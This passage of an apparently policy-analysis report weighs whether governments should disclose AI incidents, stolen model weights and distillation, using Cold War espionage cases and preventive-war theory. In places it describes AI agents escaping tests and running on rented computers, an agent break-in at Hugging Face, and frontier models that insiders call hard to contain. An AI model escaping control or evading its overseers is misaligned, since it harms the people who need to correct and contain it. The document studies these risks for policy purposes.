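But the disclosure also seems to have helped restart official talks on AI, which the two governments had not held since May 2024. On 24 April, 17 days after the announcement, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda of the coming summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In mid-May the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Geopolitechs argues that Mythos was a very important reason, and compares it to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to the system for reporting nuclear accidents. Just before the summit, a leading Chinese foreign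 policy institute cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

This evidence is circumstantial, and there are other explanations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China wanted to discuss safeguards because the United States was ahead in AI, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. Chinese experts had also called for cooperation before the announcement. AI Safety in China notes that in January a scholar at a Chinese state academy asked for official talks to resume, and that in February a former vice foreign minister urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

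If Beijing was already interested in talks before Mythos, the model probably did more to change minds in Washington, where official engagement had largely stalled. In that case, the disclosure that mattered was the one to the American government and public. There is no public evidence that the US government notified China about Mythos before the announcement. So the case shows that news of a dangerous capability can make talks more likely, but it is little evidence of whether a private warning to a rival would do the same.

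### China's missing supercomputers

China's treatment of its supercomputers is better evidence of how a state handles a technical strength. The Top500, a public list, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers using results that operators choose to submit. China first topped it in 2010. It stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, though Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the end of submissions to 2023.

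The secrecy was only partial, because two of the missing machines appeared in papers submitted for a scientific prize. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, says that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and that the aim was to avoid attention from the United States. He told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing feared tougher American action if it boasted about its computers, according to Asia Financial. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reported that in 2022 the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, also partly attributed the secrecy to the risk of American sanctions.

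China changed course in June 2026, when LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion calculations a second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Green and Long's theory offers a plausible explanation. LineShine uses chips designed in China, so Washington could not respond by cutting off Western parts. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* observes that LineShine's designers still did not disclose who made the chips or by what process, the details that would interest Washington most.

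China may have had other motives. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless. Absence from the list does not prove secrecy, since most of the large American cloud companies do not submit their machines either. The account of Chinese motives also depends heavily on Dongarra's private conversations.

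A government that hid the speed of its computers for fear of American countermeasures would have much the same reason to hide the last line of the hypothetical notice, the number of chips an escaped AI system had used. It may still treat an accident differently from an achievement such as a fast computer.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Foreign governments can often test the models a company sells, but they mostly have to guess about the ones it keeps to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal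 use only. If they did, rival governments would know less about American capabilities, so they would learn more from each incident report.

Unreleased models may also cause the incidents that other states most need to hear about, as they did with the attack on Hugging Face. A government could not wait for the weakness to be fixed before reporting an incident, because, according to Mills, researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models.

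The existence of these models is already public, though. Employees have described them to reporters, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Foreign intelligence services can learn from the news that American companies have much stronger unreleased models, so an American notice that mentioned one would add only details. Other governments may know less about unreleased Chinese models, and a Chinese notice could be the first they hear of one.

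## Why might a state keep a detected theft of model weights secret?

A thief who has copied a model's weights may not know that anyone has noticed. If the government tells another state, even one uninvolved in the theft, the news may reach the thief. Secrecy helps the government protect the informant or intercept that exposed the theft, trace the intrusion and perhaps mislead the thief. Intelligence services have kept detected thefts secret for these reasons before, although there is no public evidence that any government has done so with the weights of a frontier model.

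### A copy that nobody can recall

A company cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief can make more copies and run them without an internet connection, so outsiders may never see the model in use. A state that steals a nuclear weapon design will probably want to test the weapon, and other states can detect the explosion, but a state could use a stolen model to look for software flaws or speed up its own AI research without doing anything that other states could detect.

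Announcing the theft will not bring the weights back, which weakens one argument for disclosure. But other states can hardly discover the danger themselves, so they depend on the victim to tell them.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides a widely used framework for judging how well companies protect their weights. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, described attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and defined five levels of security. When they began, the danger still seemed mostly in the future. Sella Nevo said it was plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which covered the early findings.

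In the newest assessment, from December 2026, security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals without state backing but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. If the ratings are right, anyone who steals weights from these companies is more likely to be working for a state than for a criminal gang. Most reasons for secrecy are strongest when the thief is a state.

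### Protecting the source

How much a disclosure gives away depends on how the government learned of the theft. If the company saw an enormous file leaving its network, the thief probably expected that it might be noticed, and admitting it does little harm. If an informant in a foreign laboratory reported that its new model was a copy, a disclosure could get the informant killed. If the evidence came from an intercepted message, the thief would change its codes, and the government would lose access to any other messages it was reading.

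The United States faced this problem with Venona, a secret programme to read Soviet telegrams. *The Venona Story*, a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes how it worked. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, encrypted its telegrams with one-time pads, pages of random numbers that make a message unbreakable as long as nobody uses a page twice. The Soviet centre that produced the pads reused some pages, and American army analysts learned to exploit the mistake. In December 1946 one of them, Meredith Gardner, read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. The telegrams used cover names for Soviet agents. In the summer of 1949, investigators matched two of these, REST and CHARLES, to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the bomb.

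Prosecutors could not use the decrypts in court without showing Moscow which of its messages the Americans could read. British investigators therefore interviewed Fuchs until he confessed. The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, a catalogue entry for one of the British files, records that the investigation produced no evidence of his espionage and that his conviction rested solely on the confession. The court sentenced him to 14 years on 1 March 1950. The confession let Britain make the theft public without revealing how it had found out. If Fuchs had said nothing, he might have gone free. A government that detects a theft of weights through an intercept could easily have no other evidence it can cite publicly.

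The American government released the first decrypts in July 1995, 45 years after the trial, largely because Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pressed for it, according to History News Network. The NSA kept working on the old messages until 1980 because the FBI, the CIA and allied services were still following leads from them, which explains part of the delay but not the last 15 years.

The KGB learned of the programme despite the secrecy. According to the NSA history, the KGB agent Bill Weisband worked in the Russian section of the codebreaking centre from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, regularly received summaries of the translations while he was posted to Washington from 1949 to 1951. The CIA got its first official briefing in 1953. A government can therefore keep hiding a source from a rival that already knows about it, while the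 public and some of its own officials remain unaware of it.

Venona is good evidence that a state can keep a detected theft secret for decades. It is weaker evidence of what a state would do when the danger is urgent, because the codebreakers never read the messages in real time and most of the espionage they uncovered was years old. After the theft of a frontier model, a government might have to weigh protecting its source against preventing imminent attacks.

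### Tracing the intrusion

A company that discovers a theft may not know at first how the thief got in or what else the thief took. There are 38 ways to steal weights, so evidence that an employee took a bribe does not rule out a hidden flaw in the company's software as well. If the company closes the first entrance it finds, a careful intruder will delete its traces and use another. Investigators therefore have reason to watch quietly until they have found every entrance, and then close them all at once.

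The thief may also have taken the methods and discoveries used to train the model. A later RAND study identifies 44 ways to steal these "algorithmic insights" and finds that the insights are harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one place. A rival with these insights could build its own next model instead of relying on a stolen one that will soon be out of date, so investigators need to know whether the rival has them.

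Keeping the theft secret in order to watch the thief is risky. If the thief is still copying the weights, the company should cut the connection at once, because an incomplete set is of little use. If the copy is complete, waiting doesn't make that model any less secret, but the thief may stay to steal its successor. This reason for silence lasts only as long as the investigation, probably some weeks or months, so a government that still gives it after a year is probably protecting something else.

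### Watching and deceiving the thief

The best-known case of a government exploiting its knowledge of a theft began in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on a Soviet programme to steal Western technology. The French codenamed him Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov that July and offered to share the documents.

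According to *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss's later account in a CIA publication, the documents showed that Line X, the KGB's technology collectors, had obtained between two thirds and three quarters of what Moscow wanted. They also contained a list of the technology that Line X had not yet found. In January 1982 Weiss, then on the staff of the US National Security Council, proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply items on the list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss reports that faulty computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

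This only worked because the Soviets did not know that the Americans had their list. In an earlier case, American officials caught Line X trying to buy an embargoed computer through a front company, so they filled the shipping container with sandbags and enclosed a rude note. That stopped only one purchase, and it alerted the KGB that somebody was watching.

The pipeline explosion, the most famous part of the Farewell story, is also the part most in doubt. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had doctored the software for a Siberian gas pipeline and caused an explosion visible from space. The National Security Archive retold this account in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) but found no primary documents to support it. Weiss, who had proposed the operation and had every reason to boast of it, mentions the turbines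 but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the region, called the story "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered only one pipeline explosion there in 1982, in April, which a government commission blamed on poor construction. The Australian magazine Inside Story also argues that such sabotage would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

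Pchelintsev had a motive to deny an American success, but the evidence as a whole is against Reed's account. The claim that products were altered is more credible, though Weiss is not a neutral judge of how much harm they did.

A government could try something similar with weights. A company might leave a damaged copy where the thief is likely to look, or one with a hidden fault that appears only in certain situations. The thief may well return, because a stolen model falls behind newer ones within months. But the thief can test what it takes. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the KGB had checked its secret purchases thoroughly. A laboratory that can run a frontier model can also compare its answers with those of the version on sale. If the thief put a sabotaged model in charge of a power grid or a hospital network, the deception could also injure people who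 had nothing to do with the theft and had not been warned.

### What other thieves would learn

Announcing a theft can confirm that the stolen copy is genuine and valuable. This could help a criminal sell it, because buyers may be unable to test the copy before they pay, and the government's evident worry would reassure them. The confirmation matters little if the thief is a capable state, which can run the model to check.

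Sometimes a government would rather make the thief doubt the stolen weights, which may require disclosing the theft. Weiss argued that the Farewell deception would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then question everything that Line X had collected. A government could similarly announce a theft and hint that the weights were faulty, whether or not they were. The thief would then have to spend time looking for a fault that might not exist.

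A government also has good reason to hide how the thief got in, at least until every company with the same weakness has fixed it, because other thieves don't know the method and could copy it. It has much less reason to hide the theft itself. Announcing the theft would reveal that a company's defences had failed, but other thieves may already know the defences are weak, since the December 2026 ratings suggest that the two leading American companies cannot reliably keep out state hackers.

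### The case for telling others

Secrecy makes it harder to deter the next theft. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) put a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI systems among the ten most important priorities in AI security. The United States has not said what it would do if a state stole a model's weights, and Gekker and colleagues argue that a foreign government may reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing them is acceptable. They recommend a detailed, mostly classified policy for officials and a short public statement that leaves the exact response vague.

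A government can punish a thief secretly, for example by threatening the thief's government in private or quietly cancelling a trade concession. But this can't deter other possible thieves, who never hear about it. Sanctions and expulsions are visible, and they need a public justification. Gekker and colleagues note that the US government can usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, but has more trouble producing proof that the public will believe. The best proof may come from the intercept or informant that the government most wants to protect. So it may have to choose between justifying punishment for one theft and keeping its ability to detect others.

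Protecting allies is perhaps a stronger reason to tell someone. An ally may use the same cloud providers or host the data centres where the weights are stored, and the same intruders may already be in its networks. The Farewell case supports this. Casey sent the CIA's deputy director to Europe to tell NATO governments and their intelligence services about Line X. According to Weiss, these meetings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe. By then, however, there was less reason to stay silent, because the Soviets had probably already caught the informant, Vetrov, whom they arrested after he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death.

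Telling allies about a theft can be dangerous, as Philby's access to Venona shows. It can also embarrass a state if the spy came from its own ranks. When Britain arrested Fuchs, the three governments that had built the bomb together suspended their talks on atomic cooperation, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog. But the damage was limited, partly because Americans had also spied for the Soviet Union. Two states may forgive each other fairly easily if the same thief has stolen secrets from both.

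If criminals steal the weights, even a rival state has an interest in knowing. A gang could use the model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and one proposal would have the US–China alert channel cover thefts by third parties. The police may also need foreign help to seize servers or arrest suspects, and a criminal group is less likely than a state to have spies who would hear about the investigation. But a rival that learns who has the weights might try to buy or steal them. A careful state would describe the attacks to expect without revealing where the copy is.

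### The distillation accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of taking something valuable from American frontier models. The accusation concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and copies some of its abilities without taking its weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. (CISA is the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure.)

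According to the advisory, since at least late 2024 the companies had sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They got around the American companies' regional restrictions by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies also list which models each company used. They say, for instance, that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

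Accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models is much easier than announcing a theft of weights. American companies can see the requests and accounts in their own records, and the Chinese companies know that such records exist, so the pattern can be published without exposing an informant or an intercept. The accusation also doesn't show that anyone broke into the most secure part of a laboratory, because the American companies were selling access to the models and some customers hid their identities. And it doesn't confirm the value of a hidden copy, since Kimi K3 and the other distilled models were already public.

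Publicity also helps defend against distillation. The requests come through many cloud platforms and resellers, so companies have to compare records to see the full extent of a campaign. The agencies asked them to do this and placed no restriction on sharing the advisory. A warning can prevent future distillation, but it cannot undo a theft of weights. Some distillation is hard to stop even with a warning. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that the companies doing it can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which are harder to detect than direct requests.

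In the document, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. This resembles the Farewell operation, but unlike the CIA in 1982, the agencies published the idea. By Weiss's reasoning, publishing it might even help, because distillers now have reason to distrust everything they collect. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to check the quality of answers and detect such countermeasures.

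The accusation still had drawbacks. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is hard to prove in public without revealing intelligence. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) and, Martindale reported, warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Publishing details also gives the accused something to dispute. For example, the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

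The accusation did not stop the two governments from talking. Twelve days later Bessent told reporters about the American proposal that led to the US–China alert channel. An accusation over stolen weights might do more damage, because one state would be accusing the other of breaking into one of its most important companies. But the September case suggests that two governments can quarrel in public about technology theft and still discuss common dangers.

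### How the choice depends on the thief

Who stole the weights probably matters more than anything else. If the thief is an ally, the government gains little by embarrassing it publicly and can privately ask it to delete the copy, though the government cannot be sure the ally has done so. Suspicion alone can harm relations between allies. In 1985 Mitterrand came to believe that Vetrov had been an American plant to test whether France would share the documents, and he sacked the head of the French service. According to Weiss, Mitterrand was wrong about Vetrov.

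A government that doesn't know who stole the weights risks notifying the state that has them. But another state or company may have the evidence it needs to identify the thief. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, had to combine their findings before they could identify the agents behind the July break-in. The government could first tell the allies it trusts most, then tell others if the investigation stalls.

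No public case tests these judgements, so the last column of the table is an inference from the reasons above.

| Thief | Reasons for silence | Reasons to speak | Probable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Protects the source; leaves time to trace, watch or deceive the thief | Deters other thefts; lets allies check their own systems | Tell a few allies early; accuse the rival later, if at all |
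| Ally | Protects the alliance, and any source inside the ally's government | May persuade the ally to delete the copy | Complain to the ally in private; tell nobody else |
| Criminal group | Avoids vouching for the copy or leading a rival to it | Brings foreign help with arrests and servers; warns likely victims | Tell allies quickly; warn rivals of likely attacks without saying where the copy is |
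| Unknown | The recipient may be the thief | Others may hold evidence that identifies the thief | Tell the closest allies; warn more widely if someone starts using the copy in attacks |

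## Could admitting an AI accident invite sabotage or a preventive strike?

A preventive strike is a physical or digital attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A government that admits an AI accident may fear that a rival will see the news as a reason or an opportunity to strike. There is no public evidence that any state has attacked another's AI project for either reason. The fear rests on the theory of preventive war and on a much-debated forecast that states will sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects.

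### Why a state might attack before it is overtaken

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard explanation of preventive war in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to the settlement, because nothing will force it to do so once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a chance of winning.

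For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting a war over it. Today the declining state would win with a probability of 0.6, so a war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to it and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to its rival. Both prefer an even split, which gives each of them 50. But if the rival will soon have an AI system that cuts the declining state's chance of winning to 0.1, a war will then be worth −10 to the declining state, and the rival could take nearly everything without provoking one. If the declining state doesn't trust its rival to keep to the even split, it does better by fighting now for 40 than by waiting for almost nothing.

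With AI, the risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make such an attack more likely. A passage from the paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), puts the risk highest if leaders expect human-level AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. An accident report could strengthen these beliefs even if it didn't mention military power.

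Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. They say this complacency could lead states to underestimate the danger of an uncontrolled AI system, but could also make preventive war less likely. An alarming official report might end the complacency, leading states to take the danger more seriously but also making preventive war more likely.

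### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

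Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly severe actions a state could take. The first is espionage, which shows the state what to target. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a model's training. The state could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to physical attacks on the data centre, and finally to wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They regard physical attack as a last resort.

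Admitting an accident could help a rival take actions short of a missile strike, such as sabotage, because it might reveal the project, the site or the weakness to target. It matters less for a missile strike, because large data centres are hard to hide.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on preemption rather than retaliation, despite its name. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before Iran had a weapon. A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without being attacked first, and sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. A government that admits an accident therefore cannot assume it is safe just because it has done nothing to provoke a response.

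*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, divides the deterrence argument into three claims about a case in which the United States leads. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, which Delaney considers 70% likely. The second is that, if so, China attacks American AI projects in ways that delay them by at least six months (60%). The third is that, if both hold, the United States gives way rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can take the argument seriously and still think it will probably fail.

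### Has anyone threatened to do it?

No serving US or Chinese official appears to have publicly threatened to attack the other country's AI projects. The closest case is a proposal by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In September 2026, Stokes urged the United States to prepare for situations in which it might need extreme measures, including military strikes on data centres, to stop China from developing human-level AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The OECD incident database entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records wide criticism of the idea and no attack.

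Chinese officials can also read the think tank's proposal, and although it is not government policy, they may wonder what similar plans exist in secret. An official deciding whether to report an accident to Washington would have at least some reason to take the possibility of sabotage or a preventive strike seriously.

Iran bombed several data centres in the Middle East in 2026, according to AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*. The article also reports a warning from Jason Rathje, a former Pentagon official, that a single strike on a data centre can cripple a government system that depends on it. Iran was already in a conflict when it attacked, and there is no sign that it was trying to prevent an advance in AI. The attacks show that data centres are practical targets, but they provide little evidence that a state would start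 a war to destroy one.

### What a rival might conclude

The imagined notice about an AI agent that escaped from a test and ran for 19 days on rented computers could give a rival several reasons to act. The rival might conclude that the company is close to very powerful AI, that its defences are weak or its staff distracted, or that its systems endanger everyone.

The rival has a stronger motive for a preventive strike if it thinks the company is close to very powerful AI, because the coming shift in power looks larger and nearer. But an escape alone is weak evidence that the company is close. There is no public evidence that any state responded to the Hugging Face break-in with sabotage. The news would be much more alarming if the agent had escaped while AI systems were designing their own successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion"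 and consider it a clear case for disruption. A government that admitted to an accident during such work would confirm what foreign spies might only have suspected.

However, a loss of control also gives a rival less reason to fear domination. A state that cannot keep an AI system inside a test environment can hardly count on it to win a war. The rival might decide that the project is less useful to its owner than it seemed and that there is more time to catch up.

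News of weak defences affects the rival's chance of success rather than its motive. If the company missed its own agent for 19 days, it might also miss a foreign intruder. Sabotage during the cleanup would be easier to disguise, since investigators might blame the agent for the damage. But the opportunity may be brief, because after an incident companies replace passwords, study their records and bring in outside security experts, as OpenAI did in July. Any of these steps could expose an intruder.

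The rival might also prefer to use the opening to steal the model. Delaney points out that a state which expects to catch up quickly, perhaps by taking a rival's weights, has less need for sabotage. Poor security therefore makes sabotage easier but also less necessary. A government that fears revealing its weak defences to a rival should probably worry more about theft than sabotage.

A rival that concludes the system endangers everyone has a motive to attack even if it does not fear being overtaken. Allies could share this motive. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state's allies would have good reason for grave concern if it began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Such an attack would aim to stop the AI system, which the reporting government presumably also wants. A rival would therefore gain more by helping than by bombing, unless it believed the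 government was unable or unwilling to stop the system.

An attack might fail to contain the AI. Destroying the original data centre would not stop copies of an agent running on rented computers in other countries, and it might kill the engineers best able to find them. An attack makes more sense while the system is still confined to a few known buildings. Admitting a loss of control early could therefore carry a greater risk of attack than admitting it after the system has spread, although an early warning is also much more useful to everyone else.

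The reporting government can influence which conclusion a rival reaches. It might say that the agent had been doing an ordinary hacking test and had no part in designing new models. The rival may not believe this, but if the government said nothing about it, the rival would be left to assume the worst.

### What the law would allow

International law offers very little support for attacking another state's AI project, and admitting an accident changes this less than a nervous government might expect.

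The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Its main exception is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack. The usual test for imminence comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Striking an AI project because it might upset the balance of power in a few years falls far short of this test. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

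Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defence and argue that other states could see a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. They expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as governments recognise the danger, but this prediction does not establish that the law permits sabotage today.

Admitting that a system is out of control arguably weakens other states' claim to self-defence. The government is reporting that it did not direct the system at anyone, which makes the event look more like an accident and less like an armed attack. If the system were killing people abroad, the victims' governments would surely claim a right to defend themselves, but lawyers already disagree about when a state may use force on foreign soil against an attacker that no government controls.

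A second possible justification is countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state stop its unlawful conduct. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure may not involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

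A brief intrusion to disable an escaped agent might meet these conditions, but wrecking a data centre would not. Governments disagree about how far the law restricts cyber operations that do no physical damage, so some might think the intrusion needed no justification.

Countermeasures also require an unlawful act by the other government, and an accident at a private company does not automatically count as one. But a state's duties under the Corfu Channel judgment depend on what it knows, and a government that admits a loss of control proves that it knows. It then has a good defence if it makes reasonable efforts to stop the system, but it gives the victims grounds to act if it does nothing. Hiding the danger would be legally worse, because silence may itself break the duty to warn.

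An admission does most to strengthen the plea of necessity, which does not require any wrongdoing by the other state. Under the Commission's articles, a state making this plea must show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The action must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state, and the plea fails if the state making it helped to create the danger. The Commission cited the 1967 case of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil, and no state protested.

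A government's admission that it cannot stop an AI system would be strong evidence of grave and imminent peril. The other conditions for pleading necessity remain difficult to meet. A state could hardly show that an attack was the only way to avert the peril if the reporting government had just asked for help. A frontier data centre is also worth far more to its owner than an abandoned wreck. Necessity cannot excuse breaching the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression, so it is more likely to cover a limited digital intrusion than a missile strike.

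In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines three weeks after the explosions, without permission and partly to secure evidence. The International Court of Justice ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed to warn the ships. But it treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance for Britain. Courts and other governments might likewise have less sympathy for a state that hid a dangerous AI system if someone intervened.

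Consent would remove most of these problems. A government can invite foreign experts to shut down an agent on its networks and limit what they do. States could also agree to interventions in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Such a treaty could authorise some interventions against its members, but it could not by itself take away the rights of states that refused to join. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

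International law may do little to restrain covert sabotage, since a state that hides its role doesn't have to justify what it did. The law matters more for an open attack, which the attacker would need to justify to its allies.

### Whether a rival could time an attack

A preventive strike is useful only if it comes after there is good evidence of a threat and before the rival has become too strong. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough to time a strike well. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost far less to develop than its American competitors, surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in sudden jumps and from many laboratories.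 The spying needed to track it all could provoke a crisis, particularly because a spy who monitors a project can also steal from it.

Arnold describes two errors a state could make. It may see a threat that does not exist, for example by reading chip purchases for a national cloud service as a race to superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it may miss a real breakthrough and find that a rival has become dominant. If the second error seems far worse, a frightened government will lean towards attacking on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may attack first.

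An accident report is a rare piece of official evidence. It could calm a rival that had seen unusual activity and suspected a breakthrough, or it could confirm a suspicion that had been too weak to act on. The effect depends heavily on how old the news is. In the Hugging Face case, a full account took about five weeks to appear, long enough for a company to repair its weaknesses or move on to a stronger model.

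David Abecassis of MIRI argues that AI systems could improve themselves within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this objection in their reply to critics and answer that, in most projections, self-improving AI would take months to years to reach superintelligence. If they are right, a rival that learned of an accident early would have time to ask questions before deciding whether to sabotage the project.

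No government has publicly stated which AI activities would lead it to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as a basic condition of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can also deter, as it does with cyberattacks on the American power grid. Vague threats may discourage reckless projects, but they also discourage honest reports, because a government that does not know what would provoke an attack cannot be sure that admitting an accident will not provoke one.

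### Retaliation and dispersed data centres

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something apparently harmless. They think a state might take the risk, though, if its rival's AI were clearly improving at an explosive rate. Delaney expects a state to fear retaliation more if its target has publicly committed to respond.

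*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect of retaliation in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth launching only if the prize is at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense if the prize is worth at least about 122, while one with a 10% chance needs a prize of at least 9,100.

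The paper argues that fear of retaliation does not restrain states in an AI race, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not strike back. But this applies only once somebody has won. Until then, a state that bombs its rival's data centres still faces the rival's nuclear weapons. The argument explains why a state might want to act early, but is weaker on how it could do so safely.

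Fearon, whose theory explains the motive for preventive war, doubts that AI will remove the threat of retaliation. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear state even if a superintelligence assisted the attacker. If so, a nuclear-armed state could still protect itself after a rival overtook it, and would have much less reason to attack beforehand. Weaker states without nuclear weapons would have more to fear from a dominant rival, but would also be less able to stop one from emerging.

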